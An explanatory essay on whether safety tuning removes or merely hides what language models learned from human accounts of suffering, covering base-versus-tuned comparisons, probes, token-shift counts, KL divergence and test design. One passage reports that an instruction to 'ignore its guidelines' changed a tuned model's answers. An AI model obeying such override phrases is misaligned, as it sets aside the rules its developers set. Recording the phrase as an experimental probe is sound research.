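# Does safety tuning hide or remove what language models learned about suffering?

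## What a model can learn about suffering from text, and what "hidden" and "removed" mean

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of human text. These include many first-person accounts of pain, grief and illness, such as forum posts by people in chemotherapy, memoirs of addiction, and diaries kept during depression. Testimony here means an account of this kind. Developers then tune the model into an assistant, and assistants tend to speak of suffering in a guarded, uniform way. Someone who asks what it is like to live with constant pain may get a sentence of sympathy, a list of effects on sleep and mood, and advice to see a doctor.

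Such a reply is weak evidence about what the model learned from the accounts, because it would read the same whether the tuning removed that knowledge or only keeps the model from expressing it by default. The difference matters to a developer who wants an assistant to notice despair in a user who never uses the word, and who needs to know whether the ability is still there. It also matters to a researcher who has a tuned model play patients in practice interviews, because the answers may reflect the tuning instead of the patients.

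### How a base model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The procedure is the same for all text, but a model predicts the next line of a widow's letter better if it has picked up how grief tends to go, and this is how it learns about suffering. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. It may continue a question with another question, as Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?*, because in ordinary text one question often follows another.

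Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with example dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. The model learns to predict these dialogues in the same way it learned to predict its pretraining text. Šekrst gives a figure of about 0.6 billion tokens for this stage, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, or one token for every six or seven thousand. Preference training follows. People pick the better of two answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Some laboratories generate the comparisons from a written list of principles. Post-training may also include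 a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse, soften or redirect harmful or sensitive content. Developers mix it with the other parts, and most studies cannot separate them, so their results concern post-training as a whole.

These steps all work on outputs. None inspects what the model holds internally, as Šekrst stresses, and none contains an instruction to erase anything. If preference training makes a raw description of despair less likely as a reply, the change in the weights may have damaged what the model learned about despair or changed only the circumstances in which that material comes out, since either would satisfy the training objective.

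A small amount of chosen text can teach a model a manner of speaking almost by itself. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several bodies of training text. It never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection from before chatbot transcripts were common, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the later collection Dolma. In the example dialogues for OLMo 2, a family of models whose intermediate stages are public, the rate is between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion. Because the phrase is about the model's own nature, these figures don't carry over to language about human suffering, but a model could learn a stock phrase of sympathy equally well in the same way. This also fits the superficial alignment hypothesis proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which holds that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and alignment mainly teaches format.

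### Four things that go by the name of knowledge

"Knowledge of suffering" covers at least four things, and a model might keep one and lose another. Trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder that causes sudden attacks of facial pain, can illustrate all four.

A model can learn the facts about the condition from text. Attacks are short, a light touch or a cold wind can set one off, and doctors usually try an anticonvulsant first. Any medical reference book has these facts, and there is little reason for a guarded assistant to withhold them.

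A model can also learn to predict what a sufferer would say or do next. Suppose a woman with the disorder writes that friends have invited her to dinner. A model with this knowledge gives a high probability to her worrying about chewing in company, and to the words people like her have used to express that worry. It is unsettled whether tuning makes a model worse at predicting human behaviour, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

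Recognising suffering that a text does not name is a separate ability from knowing the textbook facts. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped shaving the left side of his face and walks to work holding his scarf away from his cheek, but never mentions pain. A model with this ability will treat this as an account of pain, but a model that knows only the facts may not.

Another kind of knowledge is knowing what the attack is like. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can learn this from words. The best-known case is Frank Jackson's from 1982, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. When she walks out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is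 like to see red. Jackson inferred that the physical facts are not all the facts. The intuition that lessons are not enough has persisted, but Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that the redness of red could in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical nature of our world.

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, agrees that Mary learns something when she first sees red, but denies that she learns a new fact. On his account, she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, which lectures do not give her. Critics answer that her new knowledge behaves very much like knowledge of a fact, since she can reason with it, for example that if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that. A model that spots unnamed pain in a paragraph is classifying a description. This does not show that it has the ability Lewis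 describes, which involves recognising an experience when one has it.

L. A. Paul applies the same thought to experiences as small as tasting durian, a pungent fruit, and as large as becoming a parent. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises her view, you cannot learn from other people's reports what either experience will be like or how you will value it. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, tries to explain this pessimism about testimony, using childbirth as one of his cases.

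Yet people still write and read books with titles like *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping that the books can convey some of the experience. *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) considers how they might. Cath argues that knowing what something is like, as with knowing where or when, involves knowing an answer to a question, in this case a truth of the form "this is a way it feels to go to war". He describes three grades of this knowledge. People with gold knowledge grasp the feeling because they have been to war. Those with silver knowledge grasp it through similar experiences, as when an ambulance officer who has dealt with shocked and injured people draws on that work while reading a veteran's memoir. Those with bronze knowledge know true statements about how war feels but have no similar experience to relate them to. Testimony can give a reader bronze knowledge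 and help her towards silver, but it cannot give her gold.

This gives Cath a reply to Paul. If "knowing what it is like to be a parent" means gold-grade knowledge, then only parents have it, but it is far from clear that people need gold-grade knowledge to estimate roughly how parenthood would suit them. In a later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), Cath concedes that very simple sensations, such as seeing red, may have no parts in common with anything else, in which case silver-grade knowledge of them would be impossible. The same might be true of some bodily pains.

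Cath writes about people. If his scheme is extended to language models, a model that has read ten thousand accounts of neuralgia could have the bronze grade, which overlaps heavily with facts and prediction. Any higher grade would require the model to have experiences of its own, and comparing a base model with a tuned one can't settle whether it has any. The tests for hidden or removed knowledge therefore bear on facts, prediction and recognition, but don't advance the philosophical debate about knowing what suffering is like.

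### Whose suffering a study is about

Research on language models and suffering also conflates three subjects: human suffering described in text, the user's own suffering, and distress that the model expresses as its own. Only the first is testimony in the full sense, although a user's message may contain some testimony.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied 25 open-weight models, 11 base and 14 tuned. They recorded each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) for sentences about painful situations and for control sentences about such things as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They used the difference between the two averages as a "pain direction" for each model, and scored new text along it. The scores identify descriptions of human pain well in both base and tuned models, whether the pain is the narrator's or someone else's.

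The pain direction behaves differently on conversations. Measured in standard deviations from each model's own average, conversations in which someone insults, rejects or gaslights the model score +0.43, neutral ones −0.35, and those in which the user suffers −0.60. Conversations with users who have a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone score lowest of all 21 categories, at −1.43, below even casual chat. The user's distress does register somewhere in the models, since similar directions for fear and negative emotion score higher when the user suffers (+0.38 and +0.29) than when the model is the target (+0.16 and +0.23). Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the pain direction as tied to harm aimed at the model itself, but grant that it may track the pain of whoever is about to speak, which is the model at the point of measurement. Under either interpretation, a result about the model's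 own distress is little evidence of what it retains from human accounts.

### Five possible outcomes

The base model may never have learned the knowledge. For example, too few people with a rare disease may have written about it for the model to learn from. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) deliberately creates such a case with OLMo 2. It compares models trained on certain documents during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, with control models that were not.

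It may be present but not said by default. Šekrst asked a small tuned OLMo 2 model, of about one billion parameters, to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 attempts it described a human day, with birdsong and walks by a river, and only one entry contained any vocabulary to do with AI. When the request was for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries had AI-style content. The model could write that way, and the plain request did not bring it out. (The subject is again the model's self-description. The pattern is what matters.)

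Safety tuning may reorganise what a model learned, so that the information survives inside the model but feeds into the answer differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds this in a task unrelated to suffering, judging whether an AI wrote a given text. After post-training, the models still represent the text much as before, but they use that representation differently when they answer, often ranking texts in the opposite order from the one it supports. In some models, including Gemma 3, the information available at the point of answering also declined, so reorganisation and some loss of information can occur together.

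Weakened knowledge remains in the model, but with less strength or detail. In the OLMo 2 experiment, both groups of models went through the same post-training, with the same data in the same order. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measures how well one can still detect that a model had read a document. It uses the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUROC fell from 0.767 before post-training to 0.731 after training on example dialogues and 0.708 after preference training. About three quarters of the advantage over guessing remained after the full post-training. The loss was uneven, with documents from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange dropping from 0.962 to 0.752 by the end of preference training. These scores only measure how detectable it is that a model read a document,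 which is much less than having learned from it.

"Removed" means that nothing distinguishes the tuned model from one that never learned the material. In that experiment, removal would have produced an AUROC of 0.5, which did not happen. In the neuralgia example, removal would mean that the base model readily mentions the scarf and the half-shaved face, while the tuned model writes generic sentences about facial pain under every kind of prompt. The tuned model would also need as much retraining to do better as a model that never read the accounts.

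In ordinary speech, "hidden" describes knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. The word fits reorganised knowledge less well, because a user who asks directly may get a wrong answer, not just a guarded one. "Removed" should refer only to knowledge that is completely lost.

The table shows what result each test should give in each situation. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person. A probe is a simple classifier used to test whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information.

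| Test of the tuned model | Never learned | Present, not said by default | Reorganised | Weakened | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to the words of real accounts | Low, as in the base model | Close to the base model, at least outside the chat format | Close on plain text; off when a question asks for a judgement | Somewhat below the base model | As low as in a model that never read such accounts |
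| Continuing an opening that someone else wrote | Generic text from both models | Specific detail returns | Detail may return while direct answers stay wrong | Detail is rarer or thinner | Generic text from the tuned model only |
| Persona prompt | Generic, or copied from the prompt | Detail that the prompt did not contain | Detail, sometimes misapplied | Some detail | Generic, or copied from the prompt |
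| Probe on activations | No signal in either model | Signal as strong as in the base model | Strong signal beside a wrong answer | Fainter signal | Signal in the base model only |
| Intervening on the path from activations to answer | Nothing to restore | Lifting the block brings the content out | Correcting the readout corrects the answer | Partial recovery | No recovery |
| Brief retraining on related text | As slow as for new material | Very fast | Fast | Faster than for new material | As slow as for new material |

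The columns for "never learned" and "removed" differ only in the entries that involve the base model. Without the base model, a test of the tuned model can't show whether knowledge was lost or never learned. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore compares each tuned model with the checkpoint its training started from, across almost 30 combinations of model and training. It tests the kind of knowledge found in school lessons and quizzes, such as science, culture and common sense.

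### Two rules of inference

Successful recovery shows that the knowledge was present only if the test did not supply it. If a persona prompt tells the model "you have trigeminal neuralgia, the wind is agony and you can no longer shave", the model will mention wind and shaving because the prompt did. Retraining can also supply the knowledge, though less visibly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports such an effect, which stayed about the same size in all six models of one check when the test left out the situations most similar to the training ones. So if a tuned model speaks convincingly of despair after brief training on despairing testimony, it may have recovered what it knew or just learned it from the testimony. The better clue is how quickly it learns compared with a model that never had the knowledge.

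The same objection applies to interventions on activations. Šekrst raises it against a study by Kim and colleagues, who computed a direction from the difference between replies that claim consciousness and replies that deny it, then added that direction to a model's activations. The model's reports about itself changed accordingly. Šekrst argues that this shows the reports depend on the direction, not that they depend on any state they describe.

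Even a probe can pick up information that comes from the words in the test sentences rather than from the model. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated their procedure on static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for single words with no language model behind them. These separated pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, which suggests that much of the separation comes from vocabulary. The embeddings did not reproduce the gap between harm to the model and suffering of the user, which was +1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and +0.30 in the embeddings. The general remedy is to run the same test on something that cannot have the knowledge and count only the amount by which the language model's result exceeds that baseline.

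When testing what a model knows, it is legitimate to help with the form of an answer but not with its content. A base model may know the answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to give it in the required format, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* gives base models a few worked examples "solely to teach the format". Form and content are harder to separate in testimony, because a good part of what readers learn from an account comes from its form, including its hesitations and what it leaves out.

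The other rule is that failing to recover something does not show that it is absent. Anyone who had tried only the first of Šekrst's two diary prompts would have concluded that the model could hardly write as an AI. When the same small model was asked whether it is conscious, its answer was no in 23 of 25 attempts. With an instruction to answer in one word and not hedge, the denials fell to 15 and nine assertions appeared. With an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, there were 19 assertions. These changes show how much a result can depend on the wording, though they are not evidence about consciousness. The strongest influence Šekrst measured was the chat template, the normally invisible markers that indicate whose turn it is to speak. Without it, the tuned models went most of the way back to base-model behaviour.

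A single guarded answer in a chat window is therefore very weak evidence of removal, and so is a single probe that finds nothing, since it may have been applied to the wrong layer of the network. The case for removal is stronger when tests that succeed on the base model fail on the tuned one under several wordings, with and without the chat template, and when retraining is no faster than training on new material. Even then, the conclusion covers only the knowledge that those tests could have detected. For example, a model that fails every question about treating neuralgia might still make sense of the man with the scarf.

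## Choosing the models to compare and the accounts to test them on

A fair comparison needs a tuned model and the base model it was trained from. Two models with the same family name and size can come from separate pretraining runs, so researchers need to confirm in the developer's documentation that one was trained from the other. Some tuned models have no released base model, including Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3*. Many other families include both. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) used seven such pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to test whether base or tuned models imitate human speakers better.

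A pair of this kind shows only the total effect of post-training. To separate the effects of each stage, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten model lineages whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. They studied dialect rather than suffering. They wrote the same requests in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies followed, on a scale where 0 means that the replies ignore the difference and 1 means that they differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after training on example dialogues, 0.058 after preference training and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. Preference training therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the fall.

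Stage checkpoints still don't isolate safety tuning, but with open data and code a researcher can repeat a stage with different examples. Kou and colleagues repeated the preference training of a small OLMo 2 model, adding pairs that favoured replies in the user's dialect. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 of these pairs made no difference compared with adding ordinary ones. With 60,000, a third of all the pairs, the replies followed the user's dialect more in all four runs. To study suffering, a researcher could leave out the safety examples instead, but these results suggest a small change to the data may have no visible effect.

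Such work needs unusually open releases. The research institute Ai2 released its first OLMo models with their training text, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints and tools for inspecting what the model read at each step (*OLMo*, 2024). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists Pythia, Amber and SmolLM among other families with open data and code. Most are small by commercial standards, but the six K2 Horizon models go up to 375 billion parameters (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). Reuters contrasts them with the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not disclose their training data. Findings from open models may not carry over to those companies' assistants.

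### Base models that have already read instructions

A "base" model may already have been trained on instructions and assistant dialogues. Olmo 3's base model went through three steps: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens, and a last step that trained it to handle long documents. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 1.1% of the midtraining text came from example dialogues for an earlier assistant and 5.0% from Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Another 8% or so was step-by-step reasoning, mostly written by other models. Together, the dialogues and Flan come to about 6 billion tokens, ten times the figure Šekrst gives for the example dialogues of post-training. The developers included this material deliberately because a mix with it scored better on every group of base-model benchmarks than one without it.

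This can make a test of suffering underestimate the effect of tuning. If the dialogues include guarded replies to unhappy users, the "base" model has already learned some of the assistant's manner. Ettinger and colleagues kept instruction data out of the first step and released the checkpoint from the end of that step, which makes it a cleaner starting point. It isn't perfectly clean, because its training data included web pages up to the end of 2024, some of which contain chatbot transcripts. Running the test on both checkpoints would show how much the choice affects the results.

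### Checking that testimony was in the training text

When training text is public, researchers can also check directly whether a model could have learned from testimony. *Dolma* (2024) describes the three-trillion-token collection used to train the first OLMo, and Olmo 3's text is public too. A tool called infini-gram can search trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can find them much as a person finds a name in a telephone directory.

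OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which is built on infini-gram, starts from a model's reply and shows the training documents that contain matching text. This can reveal that a moving sentence in a reply is a copy. It is less useful for showing that a model never read anything similar, because it needs exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and on passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. People's accounts of the same illness differ in wording far more than the renamed code differed from the original.

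A better check for testimony starts with a particular condition. For trigeminal neuralgia, a researcher would search for the name, its abbreviations and the phrases patients use, then read a random sample of the hits and count the first-person accounts. Searching for the name alone would mostly turn up clinic websites. The researcher should also search the text the model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion used in pretraining, and an account in the pool may not be in the mix.

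Filters explain some gaps. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.8 billion after the first round. They removed sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, documents that were too short or too long, documents with heavy repetition, and anything not in English. Some of these rules could remove testimony, though none targets it. A frank account of pain during sex might be on a blocked site, a three-line post might be too short, and a diary with the entry "same again" every day might be too repetitive.

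A later filter may matter more. Ettinger and colleagues scored the remaining web text with a quality classifier whose examples of good text were instruction data, chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of questions answered in simple terms. They used the scores to decide which documents to drop and which to repeat. A classifier trained this way could well score a clear explanation of neuralgia higher than a rambling post by someone who has it, though they do not test this. They also removed PDF documents that link medical information to a named person, unless the document was of a type meant for the public, so the rule would drop a hospital letter but keep a published case report.

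If a thorough search of the training data finds almost no relevant accounts, a model's generic reply is probably due to its never having learned about the experience. If the search finds thousands, the model could have learned from them, but testing the base model is still necessary to establish that it did.

### What makes an account suitable

The following account is invented. It can illustrate the tests, but for reasons given below it can't serve as evidence in one.

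> I know which chair I can sit in at each house. At my sister's it is the piano stool, because nobody expects you to lean back on one. I fill the kettle one cup at a time. When the children drop something I say leave it, and later I push it under the sofa with my foot. My husband thinks I have gone off the cinema. On a good day I do the stairs and the washing, and then I am worse until Thursday. The doctor asked for a number from one to ten and I said four, because I had managed to get there.

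The writer of this "kettle account" has had back pain for years but never uses the word "pain", so a model has to recognise it from what she does. Researchers have used clinical vignettes without keywords for the same purpose. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain sentences describe painful situations more openly.

Real test accounts should be new to the model, because otherwise a high score may reflect memory of that one text. The stated cut-off date can be a poor guide to what the training data includes. Most of Olmo 3's web text ends on 31 December 2024, but a smaller crawl of scientific, educational and general sites ran until 3 June 2025. It is safer to use only accounts that were published after the developer released the model or were never published. Unpublished accounts from people the researchers have met are also less likely than recent health forum posts to have been written by a chatbot.

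They also make it possible to ask for consent. Someone who posts about her illness for fellow patients has not agreed to have her words used in tests, and readers can often trace a quoted sentence back to her with a search engine. Contributors should know which models will process their words, whether the researchers will publish any extracts, and how long they have to withdraw. Running the models on the researchers' own computers keeps the text private and prevents a company from collecting it as training data, which would spoil the account for later tests.

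Each account needs a neutral text for comparison, because tuning can make a model worse at predicting human writing in general. The neutral text should be about as long as the account and about as predictable to the base model. Kou and colleagues' results show why predictability matters. Preference training raised the probability of unlikely replies of every kind in the largest OLMo 2 model. In their raw comparison, it therefore appeared to favour matching stigmatised dialects over British and Australian spelling (−0.031 on their scale), but the result changed sign (+0.012) after they adjusted for likelihood and length.

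Topic and emotion also need to vary separately. Most writing about pain is unhappy, so if a model does badly on it, the cause could be the illness or the mood. Four kinds of text can separate the two:

| | Calm | Distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **About pain** | The kettle account | The same woman on a night when she cannot lie down |
| **Not about pain** | Her notes on choosing chairs for a café | Her letter about a son who no longer answers her calls |

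Each account should be tested in both the first and the third person. A tuned model has learned to use "I" for an assistant, so it may handle "I pay for it until Thursday" worse than "she pays for it until Thursday" even if it has lost nothing it learned about back pain. Rewriting makes an account less authentic, so ideally the original author makes the changes and the unedited original stays in the test as well.

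### Scoring

One way to score a model is to measure how well it predicts a real account. At each position, the researcher takes the probability that the model gave to the token the person actually wrote. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

The quantity of interest is how much more the loss rises on the account than on the neutral text:

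extra loss = (tuned − base, on the account) − (tuned − base, on the neutral text)

In a made-up example, the loss on the account rises from 3.0 in the base model to 3.6 in the tuned one, and the loss on the neutral text rises from 2.9 to 3.4. The extra loss on the account is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so most of the apparent damage is unrelated to pain. A researcher who left out the neutral text would report the whole 0.6.

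Much of any account consists of words like "the" and "and", which dilute the average. Ettinger and colleagues use a variant for chat text that counts only the tokens that are difficult to learn. In the kettle account, a similar score could focus on "four", "sofa" and "Thursday". Even then, a model may predict well partly because of the writer's style.

When a model writes its own text, there is no real next word to compare it with, so people have to judge it. The best judges are people who live with the condition. They should read real accounts, base-model texts and tuned-model texts in random order, without knowing which is which, and say whether someone with the condition could have written each one and which details are wrong. Judges will doubt some of the real accounts too, so their ratings of those accounts should serve as the baseline. Several judges are necessary because a condition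 such as back pain differs from person to person. A language model is a poor substitute for these judges. Kang and colleagues cite research in which training a model to score well with an automated judge made it assign lower probability to real human replies.

Fluent writing should not count as evidence of knowledge, because an assistant will readily write the diary of a woman with back pain whether or not it knows anything that such women report. Accounts written by a model are also unsuitable as test texts. Kang and colleagues found that tuned models predict their own writing very easily and human writing much less well, while base models predict both about equally well. If a tuned model had written the kettle account, its success at predicting the text could be mistaken for knowledge of the experience described.

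### Giving both models the same frame

Tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which uses special tokens that a base model may never have seen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, gave chat-formatted questions to a small Qwen 3 base model and got gibberish. Scoring that output would have made the model appear to know nothing about any subject, so they gave the base model plain-text questions and kept the chat format for the tuned one. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers to introspective questions and in under 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that the difference in format may account for part of that gap.

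When Ettinger and colleagues included chat markers written as special tokens in late pretraining, the model began to print the markers in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly, they concluded, because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With a template written in ordinary words instead, the model scored 46.02.

Both models should therefore get the kettle account after the same plain line, such as "From the letters page:". The line must not mention illness, because that would give away what the test is meant to detect. Plain text is not the tuned model's usual format, so that model also needs a second run with the chat template. Comparing the two models on plain text shows how tuning changed the general ability to predict such writing, and comparing the tuned model's two runs shows what the chat format adds.

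In the chat format, the account can appear as the user's message or as the assistant's reply. When it is the user's message, the model has to predict what a person in pain might write to it. When it is the assistant's reply, the score depends on how likely the assistant is to say such things itself, so a high loss may reflect only its guarded style.

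## Comparing the next-word probabilities of base and tuned models

A base model and the model tuned from it normally share a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at each position. The published comparisons suggest that tuning changes few of a model's word choices, and several researchers take this as a sign that tuning leaves knowledge in place. These comparisons used general questions, mathematics and harmful requests, but no accounts of suffering. Whether the conclusion applies to such accounts depends on what the method can detect.

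### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These comparisons build on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with ...". A base model can write many kinds of text, including forum quarrels, recipes and sermons. On this view, tuning selects one kind, the helpful answer.

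If tuning mainly teaches a model how to present what it already knows, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They took 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform tone. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of LIMA's answers closely and rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

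This result was surprising in 2023, though later work disputes the hypothesis for harder tasks and larger amounts of tuning. It is also only indirect evidence about whether tuning removes knowledge. LIMA shows that a little tuning can bring out what a model already knows, but commercial assistants go through far more, and the experiment doesn't show what the additional tuning does. Even if a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, tuning could still remove some of it, such as half of what the model learned about back pain.

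Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, identified by words such as "I" and "my", so that their training set would match the tone of an assistant. This filter would remove someone's own account of an illness, whatever it contained. A model tuned on the remaining answers learns that good answers aren't written in the first person. That alone could make first-person accounts rare in its replies, even though nobody had judged their content harmful.

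### Looking up the tuned model's words in the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write a full reply, taking its most probable token every time.
2. At each position, give the base model the question and the reply so far, and rank all tokens by the probability that the base model assigns to them.
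3. Find the tuned model's token in that ranking. If it comes first, the position is "unshifted". If it comes second or third, the position is "marginal". Anything lower is "shifted".

They ran this comparison on 1,000 instructions, 200 of which were meant to provoke harmful replies. For the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, leaving 7.8% shifted. They also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, a version of it tuned only on example dialogues, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. They report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted for all three pairs, slightly less than the 7.8% implied by their Llama 2 chat figures.

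The shifted tokens are mostly words that give a reply an assistant's style. They include "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However" and "Remember", as well as words of caution and refusal such as "sorry", "Instead" and "cannot". Factual words are usually unshifted. In a reply about the smallest breed of dog, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first at that point, and its top choices for the dog's weight and length matched the tuned model's. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in a tuned model's answers comes from the base model and that tuning mainly adds a style.

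They then tried to produce the style without any tuning. Before each question, they gave the base model a general instruction and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The table gives the averages over all six scores.

| Model | Base, question only | Base with three examples | Tuned version |
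|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The safety score of the smaller Llama 2 base model rose from 1.57 to 4.29 when a page of text with three examples was placed before the question. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole his money. In the sample answer, the assistant says it is sorry to hear this, declines to help, and recommends that he talk to someone he trusts about his feelings. This is very close to the guarded voice that assistants use about suffering, and here it came from the added text. The base model's weights did not change, so it still had everything it had learned from people's accounts of suffering.

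I find this more informative than the percentages, because the knowledge is intact by construction. It shows that a model can sound guarded without having lost any knowledge, but not that this holds for a model that became guarded through tuning. Lin and colleagues report a case where a tuned model apparently did lose knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the Mistral base model with examples correctly gave the new name, Meta, while Mistral-Instruct answered that the name had not changed.

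### Measuring the size of a shift

A rank is a coarse measure, since a token can stay in first place while its probability doubles. Many studies therefore also report the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are the same. For a single position it is

KL(tuned ‖ base) = Σ *p*<sub>tuned</sub>(word) × ln [*p*<sub>tuned</sub>(word) / *p*<sub>base</sub>(word)]

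where the sum runs over all possible next words. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose, to invent an example, that only three words can follow "Living with this pain is":

| Next word | Base | Tuned | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| challenging | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.99 |
| tiring | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| hell | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.82 nats** |

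Later, the writer mentions taking her tablets with water, food or tea. The tuned model gives these words probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the base model gives them 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, so the divergence is only about 0.02 nats. Divergence declines similarly in real replies. Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most at the start of a reply. However, a newer safety-training method, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), keeps the divergence high well beyond the first tokens on safety prompts.

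In the example, tuning lowered the probability of "hell" from 40% to 2% but did not delete the word. If the model picked words strictly according to these probabilities, one reply in fifty would contain it. But chat systems often discard unlikely words before picking one. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 90%. Here "challenging" reaches 90% by itself, so "hell" would be discarded, and a user could ask a thousand times without seeing it.

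The usual measures capture this change poorly. "Challenging" ties for second place under the base model, so Lin and colleagues' scheme would class the position as marginal and count it among the 92% where the tuned model's word was one of the base model's top three. The KL divergence is large, but almost all of it comes from the rise of "challenging". The formula weights each word by the tuned model's probability, so a word the tuned model has nearly stopped using adds little to the total. If tuning had eliminated "hell" and given its remaining 2% to "tiring", the divergence would be 0.88 nats instead of 0.82.

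Swapping the two models in the formula solves this. KL(base ‖ tuned) is about 1.27 nats, of which "hell" contributes 1.20. If tuning reduced the word's probability to zero, the result would be infinite. A study of what tuning suppresses should therefore report this direction too.

Even then, the remaining 2% is weak evidence of knowledge about chronic pain, because "hell" is a common word and a model trained without any accounts of chronic pain might well assign it the same probability.

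### Why the choice of text matters

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the base model continues a reply that the tuned model has already begun, which makes the two more likely to agree. After "I'm sorry to hear that. Living with chronic pain can be", the base model will probably predict "challenging" too, because the text so far reads like a leaflet. This agreement shows that the base model can continue an assistant's reply, but it doesn't test whether the tuned model can still follow a person's account of suffering.

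Because the method compares the two models' predictions after the same preceding text, it can also make a reversal of meaning look like a small difference. For example, if someone asked whether life with the illness gets easier, the base model might answer "No. You get better at hiding it," while the tuned model might answer "It can. Many people find that, with time and the right support, they are able to enjoy the things they love again." The models differ on the first word. After "It can", however, an encouraging sentence is the most likely continuation for both, so a count might find only one shifted token in more than twenty, even though the two replies have opposite meanings.

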